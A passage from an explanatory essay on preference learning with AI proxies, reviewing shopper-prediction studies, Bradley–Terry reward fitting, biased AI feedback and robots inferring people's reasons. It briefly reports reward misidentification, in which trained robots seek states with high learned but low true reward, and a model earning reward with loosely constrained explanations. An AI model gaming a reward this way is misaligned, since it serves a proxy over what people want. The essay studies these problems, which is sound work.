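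Claude was reconstructing shoppers' reasons, but Lu and colleagues didn't compare its answers with any shopper's real reasons. They used the answers to fine-tune smaller models to write a reason first and then predict the action. The table compares these models with ones fine-tuned on the actions alone. The outcome score measures how well a model predicted whether the session would end in a purchase, counting both missed purchases and wrongly predicted ones.

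| Model | Exact next action, no reasons | Exact next action, with reasons | Outcome score, no reasons | Outcome score, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.67% | 17.26% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.17% | 15.84% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.31% | 15.77% | 4.73% | 33.99% |

The invented reasons helped all three models, especially in predicting purchases. But most of Qwen's improvement in predicting the next action came from the recorded behaviour. Fine-tuning on actions alone raised its accuracy from 4.25% to 16.67%, and the reasons added only 0.59 points. In the sunscreen study, a model's reasons made predictions worse, but the model had to guess those reasons without being given the rating.

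A reason can help in this way even if it is false. "Looking for high ratings" largely restates the click on the rating filter, but it gives the model a link between what is on the page and what shoppers do next. The shopper may have clicked the filter by accident, or because a friend always does.

Lu and colleagues distinguish accuracy-oriented reasoning, which only has to improve the predictions, from cognition-oriented reasoning, which should reflect how the person thought. The reasons used in their own work are accuracy-oriented, which they consider sufficient for predicting what a shopper will do. For simulated interviews with users, or for research on how people think, they recommend training on recordings of people thinking aloud.

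Some of the errors suggest that the models without fine-tuning misunderstood what shoppers were doing. About 86% of the sessions ended without a purchase, but these models bought something far too often. Lu and colleagues think this is because developers train and test such models on completing tasks. Someone who is only browsing has no task to complete. The models without fine-tuning also rarely revised a search. When one shopper searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, the fine-tuned Qwen predicted the correction, while Claude clicked on a product.

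### Asking the shoppers

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *OPERA*, asked people for their reasons. They recruited 84 Amazon customers, who installed a browser extension and shopped as usual for four weeks. After certain actions, a question such as "Why did you use this filter?" had an 8% chance of popping up. The 51 people who contributed shopping sessions gave 604 reasons.

The questions came almost as people acted, which limits forgetting, but asking people why they did something can still prompt them to invent a reason. Participants also received $5 for each week in which they completed a purchase session and answered at least two of the questions, so some may have written anything just to dismiss the question.

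Wang and colleagues then tested four models, without fine-tuning, on 902 actions. GPT-4.1 did best, predicting the exact next action 21.5% of the time when it had the shopper's history, a detailed profile and any reasons the shopper had already given. They report that removing those reasons consistently made most models worse, particularly at predicting how a session would end.

Their results don't support such a strong claim. The version without reasons also leaves out the shopper's profile, so the fair comparison is with the version that leaves out only the profile:

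| Model | Exact next action, with past reasons | Exact next action, without | Outcome score, with past reasons | Outcome score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.06% | 21.28% | 58.47% | 51.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.52% | 15.74% | 48.86% | 47.92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.75% | 10.08% | 43.10% | 43.10% |
| Llama 3.3 | 8.31% | 8.76% | 33.21% | 34.19% |

Without the reasons, two models predicted slightly fewer actions correctly and two slightly more. The largest change, for GPT-4.1, was about seven actions out of 902. Only GPT-4.1 became much worse at predicting outcomes, and the test had only 90 sessions. The results for predicting the type of click support the claim better, since three of the four models did worse without the reasons.

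The experiment could hardly have found a large effect from removing shoppers' reasons, because the data had so few of them. Wang and colleagues' filtered test data has 207 reasons for 5,856 actions in 527 sessions, so at least 320 sessions have none. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether knowing a shopper's reasons would help.

Wang and colleagues also describe the dataset as a test of whether models can predict a shopper's reasons, but they report scores only for actions and outcomes. Researchers could test this by showing a model the page and the click, asking it why the shopper clicked, and comparing its answer with the reasons this shopper and others gave.

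### Training on mostly generated reasons

In *Customer-R1*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) later used the same data to train a model. Training required a reason for every action, but the data had only 207 real reasons for 5,856 actions, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the rest, about 96% of the total.

They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reasons and actions, then used reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for getting the action exactly right and putting the answer in the correct format, but not for the reasons it gave. Rewards were much larger for harder actions: 2,000 for typing the right text, 1,000 for most clicks, and 1 for predicting that the shopper would leave.

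The model predicted 39.6% of actions exactly, compared with 35.1% after fine-tuning alone and 7.3% with no training. To see what the reasons contributed, Wang and colleagues removed them from the shopper's history and stopped the model from writing its own. Accuracy fell from 37.8% to 34.2%, with the shopper's profile left out in both cases. The reasons did help here, but Claude had invented nearly all of them, so the result supports only accuracy-oriented reasoning.

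The model did learn something about individuals. Its accuracy was 39.6% with the correct shopper's profile, 37.8% with no profile and 28.9% with another shopper's profile. The profiles include personality, income and shopping habits. They can help a model predict that a careful shopper will read the reviews, but they don't show what that shopper wanted to find out.

Reinforcement learning without the initial fine-tuning showed that the explanations had to meet few requirements for the model to earn reward. The model mostly predicted clicks on buttons for purchases, reviews and searches. It never predicted that a shopper would leave, even in the 40 test cases where one did, and it got only one of 76 text entries right. It still reached 24.7% accuracy, more than three times that of the untrained model, and it had to give a reason with every prediction.

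### Learning from people who think aloud

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) used real think-aloud recordings, as Lu and colleagues recommended, to test how well models can imitate students. Each model read what a student using a tutoring program had just said, then wrote what the student would say next. In one version, it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback. The study compared the model's remark with the student's actual one and measured how closely each followed from what came before. It describes the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". Invented reasons, such as those for the shoppers, may well have the same faults, which would make them poor examples of how people think.

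In automated cognitive model discovery, a language model proposes accounts of how someone decides, usually as short computer programs, and researchers test how well each one fits the person's choices. Several programs may fit about equally well. To help decide between them, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, also used recordings of what people said while choosing between gambles.

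The resulting programs predicted new choices significantly better than programs found from behaviour alone. For 69.4% of participants, the program was also a different type. Programs generally shifted from what Xie and colleagues call an "explicit comparator" to "integrated utility", or roughly from comparing features of the two options to giving each option an overall value.

This approach avoids two of the problems with the earlier training methods. It explains each participant's choices instead of a group's, and it uses evidence of what the person was thinking as well as what they chose. The new explanations could still be wrong, because a language model could rely on a participant's words even if they were a rationalisation. The better predictions are stronger evidence that the explanations are correct, since a program based on a false explanation would usually have no advantage in predicting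 unseen choices.

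## When does a stand-in for a human in preference learning need the right reasons?

A robot that learns from a human proxy mostly doesn't use the proxy's reasons. It collects the proxy's answers, fits a reward function to them and trains on that function. A proxy that picks the right options for the wrong reasons may therefore do no harm, or it may teach the robot something that works only until the kitchen changes. The outcome depends largely on how the reward function is fitted.

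### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most preference learning uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score, or reward, r. The probability that someone prefers option A to option B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the result. The function is the same formula as for the noisily rational cook with two options, with β set to 1.

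In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether an option is faster and whether it avoids collisions. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and calculates the probability of each recorded choice. It then adjusts the weights to make those choices more probable, and repeats both steps until no adjustment helps. A choice with a probability of 0.10 changes the weights much more than one with a probability of 0.95. Each weight's adjustment is also proportional to how much the two options differ in that feature, so if two features always differ by the same amount, their weights get the same adjustment.

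A proxy affects preference learning only through its recorded choices. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) represents the person's and the model's answers as two labels for the same comparison, each with its own probability. The ordinary fitting procedure treats them identically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes AI feedback as replacing the human comparison probability with a proxy's. The algorithm therefore estimates the proxy's reward, which matches the person's only if the two would choose each option about equally often.

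### Two reasons for the same hand-over

Suppose a cook prefers to hand onions across the counter because it avoids collisions, but a proxy attributes the preference to speed. In every training comparison, handing the onion over is faster and avoids collisions, while carrying it round is slower and leads to collisions. In a new kitchen, neither option has both advantages. Option A, carrying the onion down a short corridor, is faster but crosses the partner's path. Option B, handing it over at the far end of a long counter, is slower but keeps the cooks apart.

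Give the person a weight of 2 for avoiding collisions and nothing for speed. Give the learned reward a weight of 2 for speed and nothing for avoiding collisions:

| Option | Faster | Avoids collisions | Person's reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: hand over | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Training: carry round | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| New kitchen: A | Yes | No | 0 | 2 |
| New kitchen: B | No | Yes | 2 | 0 |

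In training, both rewards give the hand-over a probability of 0.88, so no number of such comparisons can reveal the mistake. In the new kitchen, the person prefers A with probability 0.12, but the learned reward gives A 0.88. A robot that maximises the learned reward picks A every time, so its behaviour will be even further off than these probabilities suggest.

The training answers alone don't determine the weight on speed, only that the two weights add up to 2. An algorithm that starts with both weights at zero will adjust them equally and end with 1 for each, which predicts 0.5 in the new kitchen. For the learned reward to depend entirely on speed, the proxy's reason has to affect training in some other way. The designers might have asked the proxy which features matter and left collisions out. Or the training data might have included a few comparisons in which speed and collisions favoured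 different options, and the proxy chose according to speed.

### When the wrong reason does harm

As long as faster options are also safer, a reward based on either speed or safety gives the same ranking. A robot that works only in kitchens like those in training could use the wrong reward for years without anyone noticing.

But the robot's own training can separate the features. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that robots trained on a misidentified reward moved away from the situations in which the reward had been fitted, and ended up with high learned rewards but low true ones. A cook rewarded for speed will look for the fastest moves, including some that involve squeezing past the partner. Noisy answers, an incomplete view of the situation and features unrelated to the preference all made misidentification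 worse.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and compares it to what happens in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. The problem can also arise without a proxy, because real people's choices can leave it unclear which feature mattered.

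A wrong reason is also harmless if the robot asks the proxy about every new decision and the proxy always answers correctly. The robot then doesn't generalise from one answer to another, so GPT-3.5's answer about the medical kits would be good enough for that one building. The difficulty is keeping the answers correct. A proxy that decides by speed will get the new kitchen wrong, while one that only writes "speed" when asked for a reason may still get it right. The robot's success therefore depends on what determines the proxy's answers, which may differ from the reason the proxy writes.

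The harm comes when a robot generalises from a limited set of answers. Suppose it has answers to 100 comparisons. In 90 of them, one option is both faster and free of collisions. In the other ten, one option is faster and the other is free of collisions. If the person answers, they will probably pick the collision-free option in about nine of those ten, and the fitted weights will be about 2.1 for avoiding collisions and −0.1 for speed. If a proxy that decides by speed answers instead, the two weights swap. The proxy and the person would favour the same option in 90% of the comparisons, yet the rewards fitted to their answers would lead to opposite choices in the new kitchen.

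### More answers and the same mistake

Asking a proxy more questions is cheap, and it can make up for noise in the answers but not for bias. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models human feedback as the true reward plus a random error that averages zero, and AI feedback as the true reward plus a fixed error that depends on the option, such as a bonus for long or confident answers.

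If the robot asks the person about the new kitchen 25 times, the share of answers for A will usually be within about 13 percentage points of the true 12%. With 2,500 answers, it will usually be within 1.3 points. If the robot asks the proxy 2,500 times instead, the share will usually be within 1.3 points of 88%, so the extra answers make the robot more certain of a wrong estimate.

Noise does have a lasting but milder effect in the Bradley–Terry model. If the person answers at random one time in ten, the probability of the hand-over in training falls from 0.88 to 0.84, and the fitted weight falls from 2 to about 1.7. The robot then underestimates how much the person cares but still prefers the right option.

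People can be consistently biased and models can be very noisy, so *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) is too neat in describing people as "high-noise, low-bias" and models as the reverse. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers consistently favoured the stockings on the right. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models to compare pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The models' judgements were inconsistent in 31% of cases on average when the order of the two answers was swapped. A known bias towards the first answer can be turned into noise by randomising the order, but there is no such easy remedy for a mistaken belief about why someone hands over onions.

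Using several models doesn't help much if they share the bias. The advertisements in the study could come before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. When the advertisement wasn't labelled as sponsored, people liked it best late in the answer, but seven of the eight models preferred it at the very end. Ai and colleagues also combined the eight models by majority vote, but the vote predicted people's choices less accurately than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model they had trained on human choices. Qwen3-8B was right 55.8% of the time on unlabelled advertisements, against 50.3% for the best of the eight. There were three possible choices, including a tie, so all these figures are fairly low.

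A few human answers can help to correct a proxy, but not if the algorithm simply mixes them with the proxy's answers. Xia and colleagues have the model answer the same questions that people have already answered. They measure how much the training objective changes when the model's answers replace the human ones, then subtract that change from the objective based on the model's answers alone. In one test, they trained a model to write summaries using labels biased towards length, with accurate labels for 20% of the comparisons. The trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries 71.8% of the time when they simply mixed the labels, 74.6% with the correction, and 81.6% when all the labels were accurate. The "accurate" labels came from another language model standing in for people, so the test shows that the correction can move a reward towards a chosen target, but not how close it gets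 to human preferences.

How much of the correction to apply depends on how many human answers there are. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that if there are plenty of model labels, the best fraction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the model's bias, n is the number of human answers, and S measures the noise in each human answer that the model's labels can't account for. With S at 1 and 100 human answers, a bias of 0.05 gives a fraction of 0.2, so it is better to leave most of a small bias alone than to correct it with noisy data. A bias of 0.5 gives 0.96. Frankel and colleagues also prove that a method which insists on removing all the bias generally can't reduce its error below S/n, however many model labels it has.

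Neither method can correct a bias that the human answers don't reveal. If the person has answered only questions about the original kitchen, where the hand-over is both faster and safer, the proxy's answers will match theirs and the measured bias will be zero.

### How often models pick what people pick

In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared training on AI-generated preferences with training on human ones. Human evaluators had no statistically significant preference between the resulting models on summaries and helpful dialogue, according to the survey *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training*. This is encouraging for proxies, but the result concerns the finished models and what people in general like. The survey also cites later work in which AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct.

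More recent studies compare the answers themselves. The rate of agreement depends heavily on the task, and on which human answer researchers use as the ground truth:

- In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a model's choices between dialogues with a caregiver matched the majority of three people in 81.3% of 400 comparisons.
- In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which compared written arguments, a model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time. Two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time.
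- In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), which compared corrections to grammar, the models' choice matched people's 77.4% of the time when three model judgements were unanimous and 57.9% when they were split. These figures leave out the pairs on which people couldn't agree.

A majority is easier to predict than an individual, because voting removes some of the noise. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used individual votes. People submitted their own data and questions to a website, received two analyses written by different models, and picked the one they preferred without knowing which model had written it. Three other models then judged 500 of these pairs, and each agreed with the user 66.2% to 67.2% of the time.

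Sun and colleagues also examined what the choices depended on and found that the disagreements between users and model judges were partly systematic. Users picked the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. The judges more often picked analyses that had used more tools and produced more files. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, but users chose it in only 15 (40.5%).

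It isn't obvious which of them a robot or a chatbot should learn from. The models had decided which report was more correct, and 37 pairs is a small sample. But suppose the models were right, and users chose the reports with better charts because they couldn't check the statistics. A reward fitted to the users' votes would then favour attractive charts even when the conclusions were wrong, which the same users would presumably not want. The votes would accurately record what people chose, but a learner would also need the reasons for those choices.

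There is much less evidence about robots and games. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) cites successful uses of AI-generated preferences in robotic manipulation and in the dungeon game NetHack. An agent can succeed at such tasks with labels that reflect general competence, so success doesn't show that the labels match what a particular person would want from a robot in their kitchen. There are few figures on how often they do.

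### Working out the reason first

Reconstructing people's reasons has a direct practical use in methods that try to infer the reason for a preference and then use it to decide what to do in new situations.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, start from a change in someone's behaviour that the instructions don't explain. In one example, a person steers a robot through the task "throw away the can". The robot walks straight to the bin when there is a shirt on the floor, but goes round when there is a drill. The method then works as follows:

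1. It finds two demonstrations that differ although the instruction was the same and mentions nothing that would explain the difference.
2. It describes both scenes to GPT-4, says that the behaviour changed, and asks for possible hidden preferences with a probability for each.
3. If one preference clearly stands out, it uses that one. Otherwise it asks the person.
4. GPT-4 lists which objects in the scene matter given that preference, and the robot learns from a simplified picture that shows only those.

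After seeing only the drill, a real robot also learned to avoid a laptop, because GPT-4 had inferred that the person wanted to avoid electronics. Learning only to avoid drills would not have taught it to go round a laptop. In nine simulated scenarios, the method generally did better than one that used only the instructions, but the improvement was significant in only four.

Peng and colleagues chose preferences that most people would find sensible, such as keeping food away from a hot stove. The behaviour in the drill example could also be explained in other ways, such as by a preference for avoiding anything sharp or heavy, which would imply something different about the laptop. GPT-4 was told only that the behaviour had changed, not how, so it had to choose between such explanations based on what people usually want. The robot's exact path might have helped it choose.

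*Inferring the Unspoken*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues, tests the same ability on a larger scale, with 290 preferences in simulated homes and other buildings. A model sees three demonstrations, then must carry out a vague instruction in a new room the way the same person would like. Xu and colleagues counted the steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the right one. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, which read a written record of the demonstrations.

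| Type of preference | Plans directly | States the preference, then plans | Is told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where things go and how to handle them | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| What order to do things in | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |

When GPT-5.5 had the correct preference, it made almost no mistakes on the first type. Most of its errors therefore came from failing to infer what the person wanted. Writing down the preference before planning removed more than half of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given videos of the demonstrations, identified 58% of the preferences correctly, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5.

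However, the preferences in this benchmark are rules such as "wash fruit before cutting it", and the simulated person has no reason for following them. Someone who washes fruit because of pesticides might not wash fruit from their own garden, while someone who washes it out of habit would. A model could score 100% without being able to tell these two people apart.

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* tests something closer to a reason. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, simulated customers who divide money between two investments, only one of which will pay out. Each customer has two hidden traits. Risk aversion makes extra money worth less the more they already have. Disappointment aversion, written β (unrelated to the β for noisy choices), makes them give more weight to the worse outcome. The better of two equally likely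 outcomes gets a weight of

1 / (2 + β)

and the worse outcome gets the rest. With β at 0, each gets 0.5. At 0.1, which is about typical for people in earlier experiments, the better outcome gets 0.48, and at 0.9 it gets only 0.34.

GPT-5 saw a customer's past investment choices and recommended how they should invest at new prices. With five past choices from a typical customer, its recommendations were on average within 5% of the best ones. But when Kim and colleagues worked out which traits would explain the recommendations, GPT-5 appeared to have learned about the customer's risk aversion but not their disappointment aversion. The level of disappointment aversion implied by its recommendations, β, stayed near zero even after 125 choices. This is harmless for a customer whose β is 0.1, who is barely averse to disappointment, but it could be expensive for someone who strongly dislikes disappointment.

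Three standard machine-learning methods recovered both traits fairly well, so the data did contain the missing information. Claude also recovered both fairly well, but Gemini learned mainly about customers with high disappointment aversion. One model's success at inferring preferences therefore may not carry over to another, although the customers followed a formula exactly and real investors don't.

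In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) had thirty people compare their system, CLIPR, with two others. CLIPR asks a few questions about someone's tastes, turns the answers into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold," and uses the rules to choose between several acceptable ways of carrying out a request. GATE also asks questions but keeps the raw conversation, and CIPHER learns from corrections. The table shows how often each system made the choice that fitted the preferences.

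| Situations | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| New kinds | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

The advantage over GATE was significant only in the familiar situations. That is slightly disappointing, because a good account of someone's preferences should help most in new ones. The new situations may just have been easier, since all three systems did better on them.

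### Different people, and the same person later

Pooling answers from people with different reasons can produce a reward that suits none of them. Suppose half the cooks in a study use the counter to save time and half use it to avoid collisions. They all give the same answers about the original kitchen. In the new kitchen, half prefer A with probability 0.88 and half with probability 0.12, so the average is 0.5. The fitted reward rates the two options equally, even though almost every cook clearly prefers one of them. More data from the same mixture of cooks wouldn't change this. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* raises a similar concern about model-generated labels, since annotators can weigh the objectives differently.

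Verma and colleagues were referring to this difference between general and personal preferences when they concluded that models could be proxies but not substitutes. Xu and colleagues' results suggest how much a model can infer from general knowledge alone. Without any demonstrations, GPT-5.5 identified 82% of the preferences about where things go and how to handle them, because many of these are common sense. For preferences about the order of tasks, it identified only 19%, compared with 78% when it saw the demonstrations. A proxy with no information about the individual may therefore be adequate for deciding where the milk goes but nearly useless for deciding whether to tidy up before cooking.

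Preferences also change, and these methods mostly assume they don't. Hyk and Saisubramanian say that CLIPR corrects mistakes in what it learned at the start, not changes in what the person wants. It accepts a new rule only if the rule does at least as well on decisions the person has already judged. This protects against a single misleading answer, but it could also block a real change. If someone judged 20 choices while they liked cold drinks and five after they began to prefer hot ones, a rule favouring hot drinks would be wrong about most of those 25 choices.

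Knowing the reason for a preference would sometimes make it unnecessary to learn a new one. A person who asked for cold drinks because it was August hasn't changed their mind when they ask for tea in November. A cook who stops using the counter for hand-overs after someone widens the corridor may care as much about collisions as before. In that case, a reward that scored avoiding collisions would still be right, unlike one that scored hand-overs for their own sake.

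### Asking, showing and checking

The easiest safeguard is for the robot to ask the person about a choice that depends on their reason. Both reasons for the hand-over lead to the same choice in the original kitchen, so the robot can hand over the onion without asking, but they lead to different choices in the new kitchen. If the robot initially assigns the two reasons equal probability, one answer in favour of B raises the probability of collision avoidance to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98.

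*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes an established way to find such questions. The algorithm fits several reward functions to the same answers, then queries the comparisons on which their predictions differ most. This works only if the predictions differ. If the designers left collisions out of the list of features, every reward function will be based on speed, and all of them will make the same confident prediction about the new kitchen.

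Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe a system that can add to an incomplete list of possible goals. A language model plays a person with each goal, and the system uses Bayes' rule to compare how probable the user's words would be under each one. The model also plays a person with no particular goal. If the words fit that person best, none of the listed goals explains them well, so the system prompts the model to suggest new ones. The same approach could apply to reasons, but only when something the person says or does fits the existing reasons badly. It wouldn't prompt a search for other reasons in the original kitchen, where speed fits perfectly.

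Peng and colleagues' system asks a question when GPT-4's probabilities for the possible explanations are too evenly spread. With their threshold, it would ask about three equally likely explanations, but not if one had a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. It will therefore never ask when GPT-4 gives a wrong explanation a high enough probability. A safer rule would also consider how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the person wanting speed and 0.1 to the person wanting to avoid a collision. If the penalty is 1 point for bothering the person with a question and 20 for causing a collision they wanted to avoid, acting on speed has an expected penalty of 2 points, so the robot should ask.

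Showing people the inferred reason lets them correct it before it causes problems. In a sample conversation from Hyk and Saisubramanian's study, a user said to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR wrote a rule against caffeinated drinks after lunch. A user who likes coffee at 1 pm would notice the mistake when reading the rule. The user also mentioned being on a diet, but CLIPR wrote only that healthier snacks were preferred, which would allow nuts even though they might not suit the diet.

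Almost all the participants in that study (96.7%) agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. Their approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can readily explain choices they never made, as the swapped photographs showed. A cook who reads "you use the counter because it's faster" may well agree, since it is faster. It would be better to show the cook what the reason implies, because the cook is much more likely to object on reading that the robot will use the corridor whenever that saves time, even if the partner is in it.

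Designers can also check a proxy against human answers left out of training. Kim and colleagues recommend testing on new decisions, reporting results separately for different kinds of people, and comparing the language model with simple statistical methods trained on the same choices. If a simple method learns the preference and the language model doesn't, the fault is in the model, not the data.

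As with any account of someone's reasons, the test questions have to be ones for which the rival reasons predict different answers. Ten choices between a faster option and a safer one would almost certainly expose the speed-based proxy, because a person with a weight of 2 for avoiding collisions has a less than 1% chance of choosing the faster option five or more times. But to write those questions, someone has to suspect that avoiding collisions might be the real reason. Think-aloud recordings or a few open questions to the cooks would be a sensible source of such suspicions, since even an unreliable explanation can suggest what to test.
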